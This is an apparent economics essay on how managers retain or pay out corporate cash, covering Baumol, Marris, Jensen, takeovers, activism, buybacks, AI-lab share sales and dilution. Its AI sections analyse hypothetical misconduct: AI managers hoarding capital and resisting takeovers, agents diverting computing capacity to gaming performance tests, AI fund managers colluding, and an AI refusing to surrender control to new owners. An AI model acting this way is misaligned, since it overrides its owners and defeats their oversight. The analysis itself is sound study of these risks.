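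The timing of payouts also matters again if shareholders doubt that their claims will be enforced in the future. Suppose they think there is a 2 percent chance each year that they will permanently lose their claim. A firm worth 100 dollars that promises to pay out everything in 50 years, with full interest, is then worth only 36 dollars to them. They should want the cash much sooner, but it would help them only if they consumed it or bought property to which their claim was safer. Shares in other AI firms would carry the same risk.

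## Managers, human or AI, who pursue growth over value

Shareholders can sell shares to get cash, but selling does not recover money that managers spend on bad projects. By the 1950s, many large companies had thousands of small shareholders and were run by managers who owned little of the stock. Economists began to ask what motivated these managers, and several concluded that managers wanted their companies to be bigger than the owners would choose.

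### Sales and growth as goals

William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximize sales revenue, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm makes a product for 40 dollars a unit and can sell 30 units a year at 70 dollars or 40 units at 60 dollars. The higher price yields 2,100 dollars in revenue and 900 in profit, while the lower price yields 2,400 in revenue and 800 in profit. The owners would prefer the higher price, but Baumol's manager picks the lower one if a profit of 800 dollars is enough to satisfy them.

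A firm whose managers pursue size over profit has less profit to reinvest. If a profit-maximizing rival retains half of its 900 dollars in profit, Baumol's manager has to retain 56 percent of 800 dollars to match it. Pursuing size therefore speeds up growth only if managers also retain a larger share of the profit.

Robin Marris made growth itself the managers' goal in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964). In his model, a firm can grow steadily only if demand for its products and its capital grow at the same rate. If capital grows faster, factories stand idle, and if demand grows faster, the firm cannot fill its orders. McNutt, in teaching notes on the model, sums this up in an equation that amounts to

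$$g_D(r) = g_C = \alpha r$$

where *g*<sub>D</sub> is the growth of demand, *g*<sub>C</sub> is the growth of capital and *r* is the return on capital. The number *α* measures how much growth the firm can finance from each point of return. Without outside money, it is the retention ratio.

Marris explains in *‘Demand’* (1998) that to keep demand growing, a firm has to create new products, enter markets it had ignored or merge with other firms. New products need research and advertising, and often low prices at first, so beyond some point faster growth lowers the return on capital. Managers then have to retain a larger fraction of a smaller profit. According to Koutsoyiannis (1975), the skills of the management team and the managers' wish to keep their jobs limit how far managers pursue growth.

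Their jobs depend on the valuation ratio, the firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. If a firm pays for all its growth out of profit and investors require a return *ρ*, the ratio is

$$v = \frac{r-g}{\rho-g}$$

The numerator is the dividend on each dollar of assets. Faster growth leaves less to pay out now but makes future dividends rise faster. The table assumes that investors require 10 percent and uses invented returns that start to fall once growth exceeds 4 percent.

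| Yearly growth | Return on capital | Retention ratio | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12 percent | 0 percent | 1.20 |
| 2 percent | 12 percent | 17 percent | 1.25 |
| **4 percent (owners' choice)** | 12 percent | 33 percent | 1.33 |
| 6 percent | 11 percent | 55 percent | 1.25 |
| **7 percent (managers' choice)** | 10 percent | 70 percent | 1.00 |
| 8 percent | 8 percent | 100 percent | 0 |

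As a firm's growth rate increases, its valuation ratio rises to a peak and then falls. Owners want the growth rate at the peak, but managers accept a lower valuation in exchange for more growth. In the version in McNutt's *Marris Model*, managers must keep the firm's market value above the book value of its assets. In the table, they reach that limit at 7 percent growth. Past it, a buyer could get the assets for less than they are worth and replace the managers. Marris (1998), in *The Completed Micro Model*, cites a comparison of matched American firms in which the valuation ratio was in effect the only measure that clearly separated takeover targets from the rest.

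After 50 years, the firm that grows at 7 percent has about four times as much capital as the one that grows at 4 percent. Human shareholders may still own all of the faster-growing firm, though their shares were worth a quarter less at the start. The last row shows the firm that Pueyo expects to win. It grows only one percentage point faster than the next-fastest firm, and its shares are worthless because it retains all its earnings forever.

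### Jensen's free cash flow theory

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) examines firms with free cash flow, which is the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least what investors require. Shareholders want that cash back, but managers have reasons to keep it. A larger firm gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Growth also creates new posts, which companies need if they reward middle managers with promotions. And managers who fund projects with the firm's own cash don't have to persuade outside investors that the projects are good.

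Jensen thought that competition for customers kept most firms efficient, but that it was weaker in new activities and in those that earned unusually high profits. The AI industry could turn out to be both new and unusually profitable. He proposed debt as a remedy, because managers can cut a dividend whenever they like, but if they miss an interest payment, the lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. In studies he summarizes, share prices rose by 21.9 percent over two days when companies replaced common shares with debt, and fell by 9.9 percent when they did the reverse. Taxes explain some of these changes, but in his view not all of them.

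Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought in a lot of cash. But oil consumption fell and exploration became more expensive, so the industry had more reserves and refineries than it needed. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. Jensen argues that they should have shrunk and paid out the excess. Instead they kept exploring and bought companies in other industries. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Vydec, which made office equipment. According to one study he cites, 30 large oil firms earned less than 10 percent before tax on exploration and development between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of what they got back ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent.

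Investors seem to have objected to these decisions at the time. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration, while industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when the firms announced more investment. Hindsight may still make the decisions look worse than they were, and Jensen blames some of the failed acquisitions partly on bad luck.

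The acquisitions hurt shareholders as a group less than the exploration did. An unprofitable well used up labour and steel, but when an oil company overpaid for a retailer, the retailer's shareholders got the money.

### What managers did with money and freedom

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, found 11 American companies that had won large lawsuits without gaining new investment opportunities, usually because the case concerned past events or discontinued products. The median award was 22 percent of the company's assets. The stock market valued the median company at only 52 percent of the book value of its assets, so shareholders would probably have been better off if the managers had paid the money out.

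| Use of the money | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101 percent |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16 percent |
| Extra buybacks | 15 percent |
| Extra investment in existing operations and equipment | 6 percent |
| Extra dividends | 0 percent |

The companies could spend more than the award because most of them also borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. In most of the buybacks, the companies bought shares from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Three years after the award, the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had invested the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions at a 10 percent return.

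Blanchard and colleagues think the managers wanted their firms to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. The three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. The three economists acknowledge that their sample is too small for strong conclusions. It also consists mostly of struggling companies, so it provides little evidence about how managers treat a windfall when they have good projects.

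Evidence from many more firms suggests that managers prefer comfort to expansion. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used data on individual plants to study how managers responded. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell only in industries with little competition.

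These findings conflict less with the lawsuit study than they seem to. If managers bought other companies partly to avoid being bought themselves, protection from takeover would remove one reason to expand. That would be a problem for Pueyo's argument, because human managers who no longer had to answer to owners might raise everyone's pay and keep old plants open instead of expanding.

The takeover laws are an unreliable test, however. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, show that the results depend heavily on court decisions, other state laws and firms' existing defences. Baker, in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, finds little evidence that the laws reliably changed firms' behaviour, which makes sense if boards could already adopt their own defences when a bidder appeared.

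Managers do not generally hoard cash, either. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that firms mature enough to distribute cash dominate public stock markets by both value and earnings.

### AI in the manager's place

Pay and status push human managers to expand, while the wish for a quiet life holds them back. An AI manager would have no salary that rises with sales and no rank to protect, and it would presumably not dread closing a plant or dismissing colleagues. It is hard to tell whether firms would grow faster without these motives.

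Training could restore the push towards growth. If developers reward a system for raising revenue or market share, it may act like Baumol's manager even if it has no interest in power. Capital is also useful for almost any goal. An AI that cared about proving theorems could prove more if it controlled a large firm, and perhaps none if the owners wound the firm up. It would therefore have reason to keep cash inside the firm and fend off buyers, as the managers in the lawsuit study did.

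When human managers take a firm's money for themselves, it still goes to people. After Pennzoil won the largest of the 11 awards, three retiring executives collected more than $20 million. This cost the shareholders money but left the human share of wealth unchanged. If an AI manager put the same sum into its own projects, the money would stop benefiting humans unless the owners could get it back.

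AI might also lead owners to want faster growth. If firms can expand by copying good managers, the return on capital may stay high at faster growth rates. In Marris's model, the growth rate that maximises a firm's valuation would then be higher, and a perfectly obedient manager might retain more profit than human managers do today.

An AI manager that really shared its owners' goals would close the gap between the two choices in the table. It would grow the firm at 4 percent, pay out the rest of the profit, and tell the owners honestly which projects were worth funding, so they would have less need to use debt to discipline it.

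### Agents that divert output

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an intermediate case, in which AI agents care about their owners' profits but also about something else. Each firm has human owners and a given amount of computing capacity *A*. An AI agent divides this capacity between useful work and a task the owners never authorized, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. The owners then hire workers, whom the firm needs alongside the AI. Finally, a disaster such as a spreading cyberattack may destroy part of every firm's output, and becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity.

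The agent chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximize

$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi\ln\left(1+\frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

- *Π* is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work.
- *X* is the total that all agents divert, and *m* is the fraction of profit that humans can expect to keep once the risk of disaster is taken into account.
- *ψ* is the weight that the agent puts on its score in the unauthorized task.
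- *b*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the reward for further diversion tails off.

Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When agents divert capacity, firms need less labour and wages fall, so the remaining useful work becomes more profitable and agents have less reason to divert more. The risk of disaster weakens this limit. A disaster would cut profits but not the agent's score, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent as the risk grows.

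The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99 percent of output. If agents expect little diversion, they divert about 3 percent of capacity, and the chance of disaster is about 14 percent. If they expect a lot, they divert 87 percent, and disaster is almost certain.

The owners know what their agents want and correctly predict how much the agents will divert, but cannot stop them. Owners also ignore their combined effect on wages and risk, since no single firm is large enough to change either. When every firm installs more capacity, wages rise and agents divert more of it than if only one firm had expanded. The extra diversion makes disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion. Unless this feedback is very strong, firms install too much capacity, and people would be better off if all firms cut back slightly.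 In Pinter's illustration, the best level of capacity is 14 percent below the market level.

This result does not always hold with two industries. If device makers install more AI, software becomes scarcer relative to devices and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. More capacity in one industry can then make people better off.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* attributes owners' losses to their ignorance of what each AI venture will earn. In Pinter's model, owners lose output even though they foresee the diversion perfectly. The diversion lowers human income, but the agents never get richer, because the capacity they divert builds nothing they could own or reinvest.

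Falling wages can also restrain diversion only while people work for wages. Pinter finds that under partial automation, when the share of tasks that need labour falls from 65 to 55 percent, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of a fixed capacity because useful AI work becomes more rewarding. Full automation, however, would eliminate wages and with them this restraint.

Pinter asked four language models to suggest values for the main parameters, and their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity. This is weak evidence, because Pinter asked the models to guess how much agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster, and the calculation adds very little to those guesses.

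In an extension of the model, owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless work. More checking does not always help, because when all firms do it, production expands, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. But if each firm has already chosen the mix of capacity and checks that seems best to it, people gain when all firms move a little money from capacity to checks.

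## Takeovers, activists and buybacks as pressure to pay out

When managers hoard or waste cash, a company's shares fall below what its assets could be worth, and somebody can profit by buying the company and paying the cash out. Marris treated this threat of takeover as the limit on managers' pursuit of growth. If the threat works, managers of a firm with shareholders should find it hard to retain all its earnings forever, even if they want to.

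### The market for corporate control

In *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), the legal scholar Henry Manne treated control of a company as a valuable asset for which rival management teams compete. Bad management lowers the share price, so outsiders can see that something is wrong and the company becomes cheaper to buy. Manne thought this gave strong protection to small shareholders, who can do little about bad managers themselves except sell.

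Suppose a company has 60 dollars in cash and a business worth 40, so it would be worth 100 if managers ran it for its owners. Investors expect the managers to waste half the cash, so the shares trade at 70. A bidder then offers 85.

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of the company if run for its owners | 100 |
| Price the bidder pays the shareholders | −85 |
| Lawyers, bankers and other costs of the bid | −5 |
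| **Bidder's gain** | **10** |

The old shareholders gain 15 dollars. Their gain, the bidder's gain and the costs all come out of the 30 dollars that the managers would have wasted. The bidder can also borrow the purchase price and repay 60 dollars of it from the company's own cash hoard.

Managers can waste a good deal of a company's value before a takeover becomes profitable. Suppose the shares would be worth 100 dollars each under better management, shareholders insist on 20 percent more than the market price, and a bid costs 5 dollars a share. The bidder would break even only if the market price fell to about 79 dollars, so managers could destroy about a fifth of the company's value before a bid was worth making.

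Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out another difficulty in 1980. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better to keep her shares, which will soon be worth 100, than to sell them at 85. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells for less than 100 and the bidder loses the 5 dollars it spent on the bid. A bidder can avoid this loss by quietly buying some shares before bidding. If it bought a sixth of the company at 70, it would make 5 dollars on that stake, enough to cover its costs even if it paid 100 for the rest. But American law requires investors to disclose a stake soon after it passes 5 percent, and the price usually rises when they do.

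Despite these frictions, a firm certain never to pay its shareholders anything should quickly attract a takeover bid, because its shares would be worth almost nothing while its assets kept growing. The fastest-growing firm in Pueyo's argument could survive only if it had no shares to buy or if something stopped buyers from taking control.

### Debt as a promise to pay

Jensen proposed debt as a way to stop managers from wasting cash, because they can't skip interest payments as they can dividends. Suppose a company with free cash flow of $10 a year borrows $80 at 8 percent and immediately pays the money out to shareholders. The company then owes $6.40 in interest every year, which leaves $3.60 that managers could waste.

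A leveraged buyout is a takeover in which the bidder borrows most of the price and the company itself owes the debt. In a 1989 paper, Steven Kaplan studied 76 large management buyouts of American companies from the 1980s. In the three years after a buyout, the companies' operating income rose, their capital spending fell and their net cash flow increased. Managers may have bought companies they knew were about to do well, though Kaplan argued that better incentives explained the results.

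Debt is a weak restraint on a fast-growing company because the interest stays fixed while cash flow grows. If the free cash flow in the example grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach 62 dollars after ten years, and the interest would still be 6.40. Borrowing to pay shareholders takes cash away from managers, but borrowing to build data centres gives them more to invest now. In both cases the interest is a payout to the lenders, which benefits humans if the lenders are people or their pension funds.

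### Activist investors

An activist investor buys a stake in a company rather than the whole of it, publicly demands changes, and threatens to have other shareholders replace the directors. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), by Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas, covers 236 hedge funds that ran 1,059 campaigns at 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. The median stake was about 9 percent, and the funds achieved at least some of their aims in two thirds of cases.

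Shares of the activists' targets rose about 7 percent more than the market in the weeks around the announcement, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. The typical target was profitable but had a low market valuation, and it paid out less than similar companies. In the year after a campaign began, payouts rose by up to about half a percentage point of the company's market value. That increase is modest, but if people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, an extra half a percentage point would cover a sixth of their spending.

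Activist campaigns over payouts and debt had an effect on share prices too small to distinguish from zero, while campaigns to sell the company raised its share price by about 8.5 percent and campaigns to change its strategy raised it by about 6 percent. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in 2009 that the gains from activism came largely from targets that another company later bought. So activists may help shareholders mainly by putting companies up for sale, which is the mechanism Manne described.

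Economists and lawyers disagree about how companies fare in the years after an activist campaign. Martin Lipton, a lawyer who defends companies against takeover bids, has long argued that activists raise share prices by cutting investment that would eventually have paid off. In 2015 Lucian Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang followed companies for five years after about 2,000 campaigns and found no later fall in share prices or operating performance. But activists pick companies that are doing badly, and such companies often recover without help. Martijn Cremers and co-authors compared the targets with similar companies that activists had left alone, and found that the targets' value improved less.

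Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure (2019) may explain part of the disagreement. They traced the positive long-run returns to the smallest fifth of activists' targets, whose average market value was $22 million. When they weighted companies by size, the long-run effect was indistinguishable from zero. The human share of wealth depends on what large companies do, and there is little evidence that activism improves them.

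### What American companies pay out

Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, spent $1.020 trillion on buybacks and $665 billion on dividends in the twelve months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion* (2025).

According to the same release, a 1 percent federal tax on net buybacks (buybacks minus new shares issued) cost 0.40 percent of operating earnings, so net buybacks must have been about 40 percent of those earnings. Total buybacks cannot be smaller than net buybacks, so operating earnings were at most about $2.55 trillion. Dividends and buybacks together were therefore at least roughly two thirds of operating earnings.

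Watts (2026), in *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026*, reports that a year's dividends equaled 1.12 percent of the index's value at the end of April 2026, the lowest in figures going back to 2002. A shareholder who consumes 3 percent of her wealth a year therefore has to sell shares to cover the rest, and company buybacks provide a good part of the demand for those shares.

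S&P 500 companies spent $825.4 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to Birinyi Associates figures in the Chinese news report *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (金融界, 2026). Profits seem to have grown faster. *Rekordgewinne mit Verfallsdatum*, a German market commentary, reports that S&P 500 earnings rose 31.9 percent in the third quarter, so buybacks probably took a smaller share of profit than in 2025.

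### Cash for data centres

Buybacks have grown, except at some of the companies spending most on AI. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, still had free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) of about $73 billion, and Amazon had about $11 billion. Kataria (2026) reports in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 despite revenue of $119.8 billion, and that its managers raised their forecast for capital spending.

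Other companies did the same. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which draws on company filings, adds up the latest quarterly figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their combined spending on property and equipment rose from $105.8 billion a year earlier to $230.4 billion, which was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations.

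The others used reserves or raised money. In autumn 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds and Meta sold $30 billion. In 2026 companies also raised money by selling new shares. The table lists these share sales, taken from UA.News' *US companies shift from share buybacks to stock issuance* (which relays a CNBC report), and what each company did about buybacks.

| Company | New shares in 2026 | Buybacks |
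|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Plans to raise $84.8 billion | Reduced in 2026 |
| Meta | $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones | Reduced in 2026 |
| Oracle | $10 billion sold and a programme to sell $20 billion more | Less than $1 billion in its 2025 financial year, down from about $16 billion in 2022 |

Amazon has never paid a dividend and bought back no shares from 2023 to 2025. But buybacks by the technology companies in the S&P 500 rose from $185.6 billion to $255.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to 金融界. It also reports that, across the market, companies' capital spending in the third quarter exceeded what they returned to shareholders for the first time since 2021.

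Investors keep supplying these companies with new money, so they are growing much faster than retained profit alone would allow. In the growth equation, *f* is large, which makes retention matter less. This case therefore only superficially resembles the argument about retention, in which companies in a race cut payouts to grow faster. The new machines also belong to shareholders, who are still mostly people and their funds.

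It is also too early to say whether the money is wasted in Jensen's sense, but many investors have doubts. PYMNTS cites a November 2026 Bank of America survey in which only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. If those managers controlled the companies, spending would presumably slow.

### What blocks the pressure

Fund managers cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. He owns about 13 percent of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60 percent of the votes if everyone else's shares carry one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through a similar class of shares. No bidder can buy control of either company unless the founders agree to sell, and no activist can replace the directors. Founder control can't fully explain low payouts, though,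 because Amazon also pays out little and gives every share one vote.

Companies without such shares can defend themselves with a staggered board, where only a third of the directors come up for election each year. A hostile bidder then has to win two annual elections to get a majority. Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids between 1996 and 2000 and found that an effective staggered board raised a typical target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent.

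The poison pill, which Lipton invented in the 1980s, makes it very expensive to buy a large stake in a company without the board's consent. If anyone acquires more than, say, 15 percent of the company, every other shareholder may buy new shares at half price. Suppose a bidder holds 15 of 100 shares when the pill is triggered, and the other shareholders each buy one new share for every share they own. The bidder's stake falls to 15 of 185 shares, or about 8 percent, and the bidder loses a good deal of money because the new shares were sold at half price.

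Airgas, an American supplier of industrial gases, had both defences when its rival Air Products bid for it in 2010. Shareholders elected three directors nominated by Air Products, but in 2011 a Delaware judge let the board keep the pill against an offer of $70 a share, and Air Products gave up. By then those three directors had decided that the offer was too low. They were probably right, since another gas company paid $143 a share for Airgas in 2016. Takeover defences that shield managers from shareholders can therefore also protect shareholders from a low bid.

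Some AI laboratories also limit investors' power to choose directors. Before Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026, raising $81 billion, it set up a trust that can gain the power to elect most of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Both arrangements are meant to let directors put safety or the public benefit ahead of profit, but they also let directors refuse to pay profits out to shareholders.

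American law has also moved in managers' favour recently. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3 percent, a stake then worth roughly $30 billion. Delaware made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, warned large funds in February 2025 that pressing managers too hard could subject them to stricter disclosure rules. In November 2025 the staff also stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave shareholders' proposals off the ballot. These changes weaken the cheaper ways of putting pressure on managers, though they don't prevent takeovers.

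### What Dodge v. Ford required

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controlling owner can still sue, and lawyers usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) for a duty to pay them. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58 percent of Ford Motor, which had more than $50 million in cash. He stopped the company's large special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and planned a huge new factory. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industry. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent and had started a rival car company, sued.

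The Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford Motor to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. It held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors could not set out to benefit the public at the stockholders' expense. But the court refused to stop Ford's new plant. It said judges are not business experts and left directors wide discretion over investment, prices and dividends, as long as they used it for the shareholders. It did not require companies to pay out all their spare cash or maximize profit in each decision.

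The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in 2008 that even the statement about profit was a passing remark in a dispute over how a majority owner may treat minority shareholders, and that later courts had seldom relied on it. Ford might well have won if he had said that cheaper cars and a bigger plant would eventually make shareholders richer. An AI manager that wanted to keep its profits would presumably know to make that argument. It could produce a detailed business case for every project, and a judge would have little basis for rejecting it.

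### When the bidders are AI systems too

AI could make takeovers a more effective threat. Human managers can get away with some waste partly because it is expensive to find badly run companies, value them and organize a bid. AI bidders could study every listed company all the time. If a bid cost 1 dollar instead of 5 and shareholders accepted a premium of 5 percent, a bid for the company in Manne's example would break even at a share value of 94 instead of 79. Managers could then waste only about 6 percent of the company's value before a takeover became profitable.

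Who gains from the takeover depends on who owns the bidder. Suppose an ownerless firm pays the 85 dollars. It will stop the waste, as Manne expected, but it will also receive the target's later payouts. The human sellers are 15 dollars richer than before the bid, so human wealth has not fallen. But they have lost control of the company, and no human investor can regain it by bidding for the new parent, which has no shares. The parent might still sell the business for a high enough price.

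Activists and bidders can also press a firm to pay out only if it has owners, so ownerless rivals go on retaining everything. A payout lowers the human share only if people consume the cash. If they instead reinvest it in firms that are better run than the one that paid it out, human wealth may grow faster.

AI fund managers raise a different problem, because they vote shares that belong to other people. If the systems running the companies and the funds all preferred to keep capital under AI control, the funds could vote against every activist. Their clients might not object, since retained profit would show up as growth in their accounts. This would be hard to sustain in an open market, because a single bidder who wasn't colluding and had enough money could buy a company worth 100 for 85, and savers could move to a fund that pressed companies to pay out cash. Collusion would be easier if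 the systems were copies of one model, and if they also ran the banks that would have to finance a rival bid.

A successful bidder still has to take control of the company. It elects new directors, who dismiss the old managers, and security guards can remove a human chief executive who refuses to leave. An AI manager that held the passwords to the company's bank accounts and servers might refuse to hand them over. Unless the new owners could force it out, the threat of a takeover would give it little reason to pay out money to shareholders.

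## Dilution by new shares and new companies

Shareholders can end up owning a smaller fraction of firms even when managers waste nothing. An owner's fraction of a firm falls when the firm issues new shares to other people, and her fraction of all firms falls when other people start new ones. Economists call both effects dilution, but dilution doesn't always make the owner poorer.

### New shares at a fair price, a low price and no price

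A hypothetical company has 100 shares worth 10 dollars each and needs 250 dollars for a project that will be worth exactly what it costs. The table shows two ways of raising the money and, for comparison, a gift of shares to staff, which raises nothing.

| | New shares | Old shareholders' fraction | Old shareholders' wealth | Gain to the new holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at 10 dollars | 25 | 80 percent | 1,000 dollars | 0 |
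| Sold at 5 dollars | 50 | 67 percent | 833 dollars | 167 dollars |
| Given to staff | 25 | 80 percent | 800 dollars | 200 dollars |

The old shareholders end up with 80 percent both when the company sells shares at a fair price and when it gives them away, but only the gift costs them anything. In general, if *n* old shares are worth *V* in total, and the company sells *m* new ones at a price *p* for a project worth *q* dollars per dollar spent, the old shareholders' wealth is

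$$W = \frac{n}{n+m}\,(V + q\,m\,p)$$

When *q* is 1, *W* equals *V* only if the price is fair, but a good enough project can make up for a low price. At 5 dollars a share, the old shareholders break even if the project is worth twice its cost.

Share grants to staff are often less generous than they look, because staff may accept lower wages in return. If employees take 20 shares in place of 200 dollars in wages, the company is worth 1,200 dollars instead of 1,000. The old shareholders own five sixths of it, so their stake is still worth 1,000 dollars.

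### Anthropic's share sales

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Anthropic (2026) notes that $15 billion of this came from commitments that large cloud companies had made earlier. If all the investors paid the same price, they received 6.7 percent of the company. Someone who owned 1 percent before the round, worth $9 billion, then owned 0.93 percent, still worth $9 billion.

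Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold about 1.1 billion ordinary shares to the public and 313 million of another class to seven technology companies, all at $83. That brought in $117.6 billion, including proceeds from the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The table follows a 1 percent stake through these sales and three earlier ones, assuming that every valuation includes the money raised. The terms of the earlier sales come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*.

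| Sale | Raised | Valuation | Fraction sold | What remains of the 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7 percent | 0.94 percent, worth $0.6 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1 percent | 0.88 percent, worth $1.6 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9 percent | 0.81 percent, worth $3.1 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7 percent | 0.75 percent, worth $7.3 billion |
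| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1,500 billion | 7.8 percent | 0.69 percent, worth $10.4 billion |

The owner lost 31 percent of her original fraction and became about 18 times richer. Her real fraction would be somewhat smaller, because the table leaves out new shares issued to staff and lenders.

The November price was probably a little low. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, so buyers of the new shares gained about $20 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the company's value, at the older shareholders' expense. But the shares had opened at $111.50, so the first day's prices are only a rough guide to what the company was worth.

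Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and it had to record the increase as a loss. No cash left the company, but the noteholders gained at the expense of its other shareholders, who had promised away part of the company before its price rose. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* blames the loss largely on the cost of computing power, which is hard to believe of a company with revenue of $16.3 billion and, according to Mowshowitz, positive cash flow.

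Staff gained much more than the first day's buyers. At the end of June, employees held options to buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The shares were worth $98.2 billion more than employees would have to pay for them, or about a tenth of the May valuation. About half of the options could already be exercised.

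The cost in the accounts is much smaller. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives share-based pay of $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, with $26.8 billion still to be recognised, mostly for other kinds of grant. Accountants generally value an option when the company grants it and ignore later rises in the share price. So the options may have been reasonable pay for joining a risky start-up, even though they later cost the other shareholders a great deal.

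The founders kept a majority of the votes through all of these sales. The shares the technology companies hold generally carry no vote, and a single special share with no claim to profits gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, as Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* explains. Anthropic could keep issuing shares until the founders' financial stake was tiny, and they would still have that majority.

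### The two percent dilution

An investor who owned every existing company would still fall behind the economy if much of its growth came from new companies. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, tried to measure this gap. American corporate profits had stayed at roughly 8 to 10 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) since 1929, so total profits had grown about as fast as the economy. Profits per share had grown more slowly because the number of shares kept rising.

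They measured the gap in two ways. One compared growth in dividends per share with growth in GDP, after inflation, in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. The last column below shows the return to someone who reinvested every dividend, and comes from the same data.

| Yearly averages | Dividends per share | GDP | Gap | Return with dividends reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries that escaped major war damage | 0.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 2.3 points | 6.4 percent |
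| Nine countries damaged by war | −1.4 percent | 2.7 percent | 4.1 points | 4.0 percent |
| United States alone | 0.6 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.7 points | 6.7 percent |

The other method uses only American share prices. If the total value of the stock market grows by a fraction *c* while the average share price grows by *r*, then

$$\text{net dilution} = \frac{1+c}{1+r} - 1$$

If the market's value rises tenfold while share prices rise fivefold, the number of shares, adjusted for splits, has doubled. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the ratio of the market's value to its price index rose 5.49-fold, or 2.3 percent a year.

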